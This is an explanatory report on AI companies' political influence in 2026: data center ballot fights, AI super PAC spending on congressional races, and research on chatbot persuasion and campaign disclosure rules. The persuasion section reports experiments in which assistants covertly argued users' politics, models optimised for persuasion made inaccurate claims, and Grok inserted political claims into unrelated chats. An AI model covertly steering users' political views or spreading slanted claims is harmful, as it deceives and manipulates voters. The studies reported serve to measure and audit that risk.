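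Cost was probably not the obstacle. Rogers and Middleton assumed that each mailing in Oregon cost 75 cents. At that rate, a company could have sent a voting guide to each of the roughly 4,100 people who voted in Port Washington for about $3,000. But the Oregon guides moved margins by no more than 6 points, and the Port Washington initiative passed by 33 points. An ordinary opposition campaign would probably have lost there and in the Ohio towns where restrictions won more than 70% of the vote. Nobody has tested what a very expensive campaign would do in a small town.

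### What the votes say about AI safety rules

These results are weak evidence of how people would vote on rules for AI models, because the measures limit land, electricity, water and money. In Grove City, for example, developers now need voters' approval for any project that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. That rule applies whether or not the project involves AI, and a company could obey it and still release a dangerous model.

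Opponents' reasons were mostly local too. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Levy describes an alliance of conservative farmers and left-leaning environmental groups worried about water, pollution and shrinking farmland. Michael Swartz, who led the Harwood campaign, worried about noise near an elementary school and objected to the secrecy around the project. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital, and Swartz said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began.

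In the exit poll, 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the poll combined the two, someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control of AI could give the same answer.

Data centers were easy to oppose partly because voters can picture a large building near a school and know what they pay for power. An AI safety initiative would lack these advantages, since few voters could judge a requirement to test models. But a safety rule would not require a town to turn down $5.5 million a year, so AI companies would have less to offer voters in return for a no vote.

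Local restrictions could still affect AI development by slowing construction. At least 20 data center projects worth $41 billion were canceled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Heatmap data that Bisnow cites. But a developer that loses in one town can try another, and a local ban places no conditions on the models the company trains there.

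## AI super PACs and candidates who back safety rules

Local votes can stop a data center, but legislators set most of the rules for AI models. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the president of OpenAI, wants lighter regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

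### The model taken from Fairshake

Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built up a very large fund for the 2024 elections, spent some of it to help friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties, and used the rest to attack candidates who favored rules the industry opposed.

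Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, and Fairshake took credit. White (2026) recalls in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

Such an attack is also a warning to everyone else in Congress. If a group spends $10 million to defeat one candidate and 100 legislators then drop their plans for new rules, that works out to $100,000 per legislator. But the warning works only if legislators believe the money caused the defeat, so the group has a reason to claim as many wins as it can.

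The advertisements rarely mention the industry that pays for them. The Texas Tribune reports that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, promoted the Texas candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports that AI and crypto groups there instead promised that their candidates would fight President Trump. The names of Public First's super PACs, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, also don't reveal a connection to AI.

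Polls explain why the advertisements were silent on AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March survey in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In another survey, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. An advertisement in favor of AI would have raised an unpopular subject that decided few people's votes.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, doubted from the start that the model would work for AI. He told the news site NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI, so a super PAC cannot count on a complacent public. His argument is plausible, since most people can ignore cryptocurrency but may worry about AI at work or a data center nearby. However, Carson had an interest in predicting his opponents' failure.

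### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future started in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million in 2025. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the group.

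| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, with lighter regulation | Stronger safeguards, with state laws left in place unless Congress passes stronger ones |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |

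The super PAC Leading the Future said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed $50.3 million. The larger figure includes money raised by nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors, so outsiders can't check it.

The network's main goal is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry argues 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. Leading the Future's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told NOTUS that AI leadership will define economic growth and national security, and that lawmakers should not let "demagoguery" distract them.

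The complaint about conflicting state laws is reasonable, because a developer usually releases the same model in every state. But a single set of rules could be strict or weak, and the two networks disagree mainly about what it should contain and whether state laws should end before Congress agrees on a replacement. Attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025, and members of both parties opposed them.

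Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI was advancing faster than the government's ability to manage its risks, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards. It wanted developers to be open about how they manage risk, and it supported rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company said these policies would bring more scrutiny of its own work.

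By July, Anthropic (2026) had decided that transparency alone was not enough. It gave another $20 million and called for governments to have the power to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These rules would restrict Anthropic too, but the company also has commercial interests. For instance, its proposed limits on chip exports would hold back Chinese competitors.

Anthropic said that Public First Action could not spend either gift to help or oppose candidates at any level of government. Many people had thought the first gift was for candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described it that way in its headline, and Anthropic's February announcement did not mention the restriction.

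The restriction on Anthropic's gift matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for research and public education frees other donors' money for elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It could have done so without using Anthropic's gift. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the nonprofit said at the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, and that only $20 million of that came from Anthropic.

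The terms also did not cover personal donations by Anthropic's staff. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and other executives and employees contributed too. Some of the network's donors worked at Google and OpenAI.

### Meta's committees in the states

Meta concentrated on state elections. When it launched its super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September 2025, Congress seemed unlikely to pass major technology rules, and state legislatures had become the industry's biggest problem, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025).

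Meta put $45 million into that committee and $20 million into another for California. It spread the $65 million across four super PACs, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). The committees spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas and about the same amount to support the campaign for governor of California by Xavier Becerra, the former attorney general who had sued Uber and Lyft.

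On its website, Meta describes the candidates it planned to help through these committees as "aligned with Meta’s policy priorities". It also says it expects nothing in return for its campaign contributions. Both statements can be true, because a company doesn't need a promise from a candidate who already agrees with it.

In July and August 2026, the committees refunded $25 million to Meta, leaving $40 million of the original commitment. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them. Meta may have feared a backlash against its candidates or found too few state races worth the money.

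### The New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the June 23 primary was almost certain to win the seat.

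By the end of January, Leading the Future had entered only two congressional races, one of them to oppose Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that spending like this is partly a signal to other politicians. In his account, Leading the Future wanted to show that legislators who push AI regulation without consulting the industry will face attacks, while Public First wanted to show that they can count on its support.

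Estimates of the spending differ mainly because they count different groups. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, for a total of about $23 million. Sledge, using FEC records, puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million. Rounding, or a different view of which committees belong to Public First, could explain the gap of about $2 million. Rogelberg's total is $27 million because it includes all pro-safety AI super PACs, which together spent $19 million.

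By any of these counts, Bores's AI industry supporters outspent his AI industry opponents by at least three to two. The race accounted for 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, and he finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member who supports AI regulation. Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on new data centers and campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

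Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety rules, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

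The rise in the polls is evidence for Calvin's account, but the attacks were not the only change in the race. Public First and its allies spent at least $13 million promoting Bores, and candidates often gain support as voters get to know them. It is equally hard to credit Leading the Future with his defeat, because observers had expected Lasher to win and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

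It was also unclear whether the race would discourage other legislators from sponsoring safety bills. Bores drew $8 million in attacks and lost, but he received even more money in support and became nationally known. The effect on future sponsors depends largely on whether Public First would defend them as generously, and few networks could spend $13 million on every candidate who needs help.

### From early wins to the losses of November

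On the first night of primaries in March, Leading the Future won all three Republican races it had entered, after spending at least $500,000 on each. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* predicted that the winners, in two Texas districts and one in North Carolina, were almost certain to reach Congress. Public First had mixed results that night. It had spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, who led by only a little more than 1,000 votes.

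Later in March, Think Big spent more than $1 million to help the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. return to the House from Illinois. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him, and he lost. According to Brown, both groups opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology. Public First supports safety rules, but it did not back every candidate who wanted strict ones.

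After the primaries, Leading the Future largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Hashim and Irwin note that it even spent $200,000 to help Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

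Leading the Future was also running short of donors. It reported no new contributions for the third quarter, and Brockman canceled a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff objected. A spokesman for Ron Conway, an investor who had helped fund the group, said Conway regretted giving. Meanwhile, other super PACs began spending on the side of AI safety rules, including the Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers fund.

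In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. Altman wasn't neutral, because his company's president was one of the largest donors and its employees were angry about it. He also spoke a month before the general election. But he had little reason to exaggerate the failure of a campaign closely associated with his company.

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, and its candidate lost. Two of its affiliated super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. White put the total at nearly $4.1 million the morning after the vote, perhaps before all the late spending reports were in. The winner, Democrat Annie Andrews, had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline."

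Laurie Buckhout, the Republican whom Leading the Future had helped with $509,000 in North Carolina's 1st District, won in March but lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The Guardrails Alliance had spent $612,000 against her. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) includes an advertisement that attacked Buckhout for accepting an AI super PAC's support.

Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Its network had spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th District, and he lost his seat. But it had also spent $960,000 to help a Republican in Alabama win his primary, and he lost in November. It had spent more on Bores than on any other candidate.

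National politics could explain many of these results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Most of the Republicans in close races lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them. A Republican without AI money might also have lost in South Carolina.

### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake claimed after the 2026 election that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

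If each of the 74 favorites had a 95% chance of winning without help, about 70 would have won anyway, so Fairshake could take credit for four wins at most. Its record in the competitive races was 56%, close to a coin toss. Its record was similar in dollar terms, as roughly half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. That included much of the $64 million the crypto industry spent in Ohio, where Brown won a return to the Senate.

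On election night, White counted in *Election results* 88 seats where AI and crypto super PACs had spent on the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats (91%), but 28% of their money had backed the losing side, because they spent far more per contest where they lost.

In California, technology donors mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*. Their spending was less successful when voters noticed it. Jackie Elward, a city council member with union support, made the outside money a theme of her campaign and won an Assembly seat, even though a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million supporting her opponent.

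A super PAC's poor record in close races can also mislead, since it may lose often only because it helps candidates who are already struggling. Leading the Future's move to safe seats likely raised its win rate at a time when it was probably losing influence.

Money spent in a safe seat can still decide which member of the dominant party goes to Congress if the primary is open. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober in his Texas primary, and he won the nomination for a Republican seat. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the aim is "to elect kindred spirits" rather than change opponents' minds.

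### Whether legislators drop or soften their bills

A super PAC could lose most of its close races and still succeed if legislators became afraid to regulate the industry. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told The Texas Tribune that when an industry spends heavily, policymakers will probably listen to it and "may be afraid of making them angry". An AI company could gain more from a change to one important bill than from several seats in Congress.

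There is little direct evidence that this happened in 2026. In the clearest case of pressure, the White House, not a super PAC, pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia kept speaking out on AI safety, criticized AI super PACs in his campaign and won his June primary for the state Senate, according to Axios.

California passed Adam's Law, its chatbot law, even though Meta had a well-funded political committee in the state. Legislators weakened the bill late in the session, but no evidence so far connects those changes to election spending rather than ordinary lobbying.

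Many candidates evidently thought criticizing the industry would help them. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on holding technology companies accountable. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for regulation and urges Democrats to keep using this message, so it had an interest in a high count. But the total is large enough that the trend is probably real.

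In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election. He won, even though Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million to help his opponent.

These cases involve people who were willing to oppose the industry publicly, so they leave out legislators who quietly decided against writing a bill. To detect whether attacks deter legislators in this way, researchers could compare the bills that similar legislators sponsored before and after a super PAC attacked one of their colleagues. They would also need to account for legislators who changed their minds because of lobbying or events.

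Gifts to President Trump may have mattered more than the super PACs' spending on Congress. In September 2026, technology executives had lunch with him at the White House, and their companies later signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety that the government has no role in enforcing. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reports that those executives, their families and their companies had given $227 million to Trump's campaigns and projects, including his new White House ballroom. That is almost three times what AI super PACs spent on Congress. But Trump already opposed strict AI rules, so he might have accepted a voluntary agreement without the gifts.

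### How this route compares with ballot spending

Influencing a congressional election usually costs less than fighting a large ballot measure. The AI super PACs spent an average of about $1.2 million per seat, while the gig companies spent about $204 million to pass Proposition 22. Even the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores would barely have paid for the minimum number of signatures needed to put a statute on California's ballot.

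A successful ballot measure like Proposition 22 gives its sponsor more certainty than helping to elect a friendly candidate, because it puts the sponsor's own wording into law. A friendly member of the House has one vote out of 435, faces reelection after two years, and may disagree with the donor on the details of a bill. But a legislator can influence many bills, including ones nobody had thought of when the super PAC spent its money.

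Candidate elections also make it easier for a company to avoid mentioning AI. A campaign against an AI safety initiative would have to give voters a reason to reject it, and opponents could respond. A super PAC with the same goal can run ads about a candidate's loyalty or opposition to Trump, and voters may never learn that AI was the reason for the ads. FEC reports identify a super PAC's donors, but its spending can be harder to trace. Leading the Future, for example, sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

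Candidate races also carry a greater risk of political debts, which Justice Powell saw no sign of in ballot measures. An elected legislator can return a favor even if the super PAC never spoke to the campaign.

Leading the Future most wanted a single set of AI rules for every state. It could not have achieved this through a ballot measure, because only the federal government can impose such rules and the United States holds no national votes on laws. If Congress passed them, they could override ordinary state laws and state initiatives, including any initiative that a state's own legislature could amend only with a seven-eighths vote.

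## Reaching voters through a company's own products

Campaign finance reports record the advertising a company buys fairly well, but they show less of what it does with its own product, which may already be on millions of voters' phones. The gig companies used their apps to campaign for Proposition 22 in 2020. A company that makes a chatbot could go further and argue with each user individually, and researchers have recently measured how well that might work.

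### The Proposition 22 messages

Uber, Lyft and other gig companies sent customers and workers a stream of in-app notifications and emails, the Los Angeles Times reported. The messages suggested that drivers wanted to remain contractors and that a yes vote would be best for them. Drivers could hardly avoid the notifications because they had to open the app to work.

On October 22, 2020, two Uber drivers and two nonprofits sued the company in San Francisco. They complained that pop-up messages implied drivers could lose their jobs if they did not support Proposition 22, according to Law360's *Uber Drivers Say Pressure To Back Prop. 22 Violates The Law* (2020). One of the drivers, Hector Castellanos, said Uber kept asking whether they supported it: "They make us feel like we have to say 'yes'" (Legal Aid at Work's *California Class Action Alleges that Uber is Illegally Coercing Drivers to Support*).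 The suit relied on a century-old California right to be free from political coercion in the workplace. The drivers therefore argued that they were already employees, the question Proposition 22 was meant to settle.

Six days before the election, Judge Richard Ulmer declined to intervene. He wrote that the drivers had sued too late, since Uber's campaign in the driver app had begun in August, Courthouse News reported. He also saw no evidence that Uber had punished any driver for not supporting the initiative. His order did not settle how far a company may go in using a work app for politics.

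It is also hard to tell how much of this campaigning the spending totals include. CalMatters puts Uber's contribution at $59.5 million in cash and in-kind contributions (goods or services given instead of money), but that total doesn't show what value, if any, Uber put on its messages. California generally values in-kind contributions at their market price but exempts an organization's spending on messages to its own members, employees and shareholders. Riders don't belong to any of these groups. The exemption would have covered messages to drivers if they were employees, but Uber denied that they were.

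Market price is a loose standard for valuing messages a company shows its own users. Suppose a company shows a message 100 million times, at almost no cost to itself. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites Google rates of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views for YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The messages would be worth $270,000 to $810,000 at those rates, but $5 million at the $50 per 1,000 that campaign professionals estimated for the 2024 election.

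Even $5 million would have been small compared with the $200 million campaign, so the messages probably did not hide much of its cost. The more important advantage was that the unions could not buy space in Uber's app at any price. Nobody knows how many votes the messages changed, because the people who received them also saw the companies' other advertising.

### What a conversation adds

Unlike a notification, which gives every user the same short text, a chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections. The most relevant test for ballot campaigns is in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). About 500 people rated, from 0 to 100, their support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. People who answered below 20 then talked to either a chatbot that argued for the measure or a control chatbot.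 People above 80 talked to either a chatbot that argued against it or a control, and everyone in between talked to a chatbot that argued for one side or the other.

In an experiment on a drug law, the chatbot arguing in favor raised support among skeptics by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated*. In the same team's experiment on the 2024 presidential election, with more than 2,300 participants, chatbots moved support for a candidate by only 2 to 3 points on a similar scale (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Voters have firmer views of presidential candidates than of an unfamiliar drug law, which probably explains much of the difference.

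The Massachusetts result is weaker evidence about votes than it may seem. Only 50 strong opponents talked to the chatbot that favored the measure, and 49 talked to the control. A person who moved from 10 to 25 on the scale would probably still vote no.

Accounts differ on what participants knew. According to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, 2025), they knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the paper's supplement, however, Lin and colleagues told participants in the presidential experiment that the AI was neutral, and revealed its instructions afterward. The supplement is the better source on procedure. If it is right, the experiment resembles a situation in which voters use a chatbot whose maker has an undisclosed interest in the vote.

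*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

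Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

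The models that made the most claims also tended to make more false ones. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

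The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A developer that wanted to influence a vote might therefore get most of the effect from true facts chosen to favor its side, and fact-checkers would find little to object to in such answers.

### Debaters, petitions and fading effects

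More recent models have outperformed expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these models with professional canvassers and with elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions on British policies by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, so it apparently won because it could supply far more information in the same conversation.

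When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore get the most from conversations in the last weeks before a vote, when many people are already receiving their ballots by mail.

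Chatbots can also get people to act on opinions they already have. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), British adults talked to an AI model about a real online petition, which they could then sign with their name and email address. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The information-heavy approach that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures.

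This result matters for initiatives because sponsors in California were paying about $15 a signature in 2026, and a chatbot that found willing supporters and sent them to a petition table could lower that cost. But a California initiative petition needs a handwritten signature on paper, which takes more effort than filling in a web form at the end of a paid survey.

### Why ordinary use is different

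Participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics, but a campaign has to find people who will do so without being paid. Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Even when they offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

Their unpaid version cost $3.68 per conversation. They assumed that each conversation would raise the chance of a vote by five percentage points, the effect their survey experiment found after five weeks, which gives $74 per vote. They estimated that video advertising would cost $100 per vote. This comparison favors the chatbot because they assumed it would keep its full survey effect in real life, while a video would keep 1% of its effect. Oregon's voting guides cost $1.84 per net vote in a real election.

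A developer's position is different because people already use its product. Running the model accounted for only about five cents of the $3.68. If a developer could start the same conversations with its own users, with the same effect, each vote would cost about $1. But most people open a chatbot for some other reason.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant could change users' political views by covertly arguing with them during ordinary conversations. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,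 whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary. The researchers also measured how each approach affected a hypothetical ballot vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no effect, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

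This gap exists partly because the assistant did not always have an opportunity to make its argument. The researchers chose a subject that fits easily into conversations about jobs and money, but 40% of users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the assistant mention it. Even among users who did see the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a long discussion.

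Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the assistant as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A developer that tried this would risk losing customers and damaging its reputation to gain a small number of votes. If half of a state's voters used its chatbot and each became 1 percentage point more likely to vote its way, the statewide result would move by half a point. A shift of that size could have reversed California's 2012 tobacco tax vote, but few other results.

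The experiment did not test the case that should worry voters most, in which someone asks a chatbot about a measure and gets a slanted answer. The chatbot then doesn't need an opening to bring up the measure, and a voter facing a long ballot may have little other information. The effect could be well above 1 point, though probably below 21, because the voter would get a short answer rather than a sustained argument. The researchers also deliberately kept their instructions to the model restrained and did not train it to persuade.

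Such questions are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. About 0.01%, or one in 10,000, asked for a voting recommendation. Interest does rise around elections. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the share of political conversations rose about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

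### Who may use the tools, and who controls them

In a real campaign, both sides could use AI. Candidates' campaigns already have bots that hold personalized text conversations with thousands of voters at once (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). If both sides have equally persuasive chatbots, much of the advantage should cancel out, as it can with advertising.

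Equal access depends partly on AI developers. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit customers from using its products to produce or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it was banning campaign applications until it better understood how effective personalized persuasion might be. Research since then gives OpenAI more reason for caution.

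However, a rule for customers does not govern what the developer's own chatbot tells voters. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone relies on the same few models, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. Smaller models can partly reduce this dependence. In the 2025 experiments, the team made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the best of several draft replies. A campaign with modest resources could do the same without a large developer's permission.

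Developers have made general commitments about their chatbots' answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) promises comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses on political topics. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT supplies registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a group that compiles them with election officials. Supplying this information helps people vote but does not address how ChatGPT should describe the arguments about a ballot measure.

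The conflict of interest would be greatest on a measure about AI. If OpenAI's 2025 chatbot initiative had reached the ballot, a voter who asked ChatGPT about it would have been using a product made by the initiative's sponsor. Balance is also hard to define in such a case, because an answer could give both sides equal space and still leave out the strongest objection.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This is the best-known example of a chatbot pushing a political claim, though it did not involve a ballot measure. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the remarks were so out of place. A slight bias in answers to people who had asked about the subject would have been harder to notice.

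In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy on such steering. Under the proposal, as described in *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026), companies that steer chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. It is unclear whether "ideological" would include a company's commercial interest in defeating a safety rule.

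Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, because even hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers. For a ballot measure on AI, auditors could put the same questions to several developers' models, including one whose developer has no stake in the result. They could also compare a model's answers on that measure with its answers on an unrelated one, and repeat these tests throughout the campaign in case the developer changes the model.

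## Disclosure rules, spending caps and their effects

Since *Bellotti*, US states cannot cap how much companies spend on ballot campaigns, but they can require campaigns to disclose their donors. Courts uphold these disclosure rules far more often than they uphold spending caps. There is limited evidence that disclosure changes how people vote, and donors can hide their identities in several ways.

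### Where the trail from donor to advertisement breaks

Suppose an AI company gives $10 million to a ballot committee that opposes a safety initiative. The committee registers with the state and reports the gift and, later, what it paid for television time. Its advertisement names the committee and, in some states, its largest donors. A viewer can connect the advertisement to the company only if all of these steps work.

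A committee's name often doesn't show who funds it, because the organizers choose the name. For example, the billionaire-funded committee against California's 2026 wealth tax named itself after doctors and teachers.

A nonprofit can hide the donor altogether. In October 2012, an Arizona nonprofit called Americans for Responsible Leadership gave $11 million to a California committee fighting a tax increase and supporting limits on unions' political spending. California's regulator went to court to learn where the money had come from. The day before the vote, the group said it had come from a second nonprofit, which had received it from a third. Voters approved the tax increase and rejected the limits on unions. The state later fined two of the groups $1 million, and a 2014 law made nonprofits that spend heavily on California campaigns name their donors.

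Federal rules still leave this gap open. In 2026, a nonprofit only a few weeks old gave at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs and did not have to name its donors, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC's apparent straw donor scheme* describes a complaint about another new nonprofit, which appears to have passed millions of dollars to a super PAC in Alaska's Senate race.

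Some groups time their reports so that voters learn the donors' names too late. Lead Left PAC spent more than $2.4 million on advertisements in Democratic primaries and kept its donors secret until after the primaries, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. The Center concedes that this tactic is legal. It is harder to use in a California ballot campaign, because committees there must report any contribution of $1,000 or more within 24 hours during the 90 days before an election.

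### The food companies' hidden fund

The best-documented case of concealment in a ballot campaign began after California voters rejected Proposition 37, a 2012 initiative to label genetically modified food. Food companies had helped defeat the measure, and some of them were publicly criticized for it. Their trade group, the Grocery Manufacturers Association, expected the same criticism in Washington State, where voters would decide on a similar measure, Initiative 522, in 2013.

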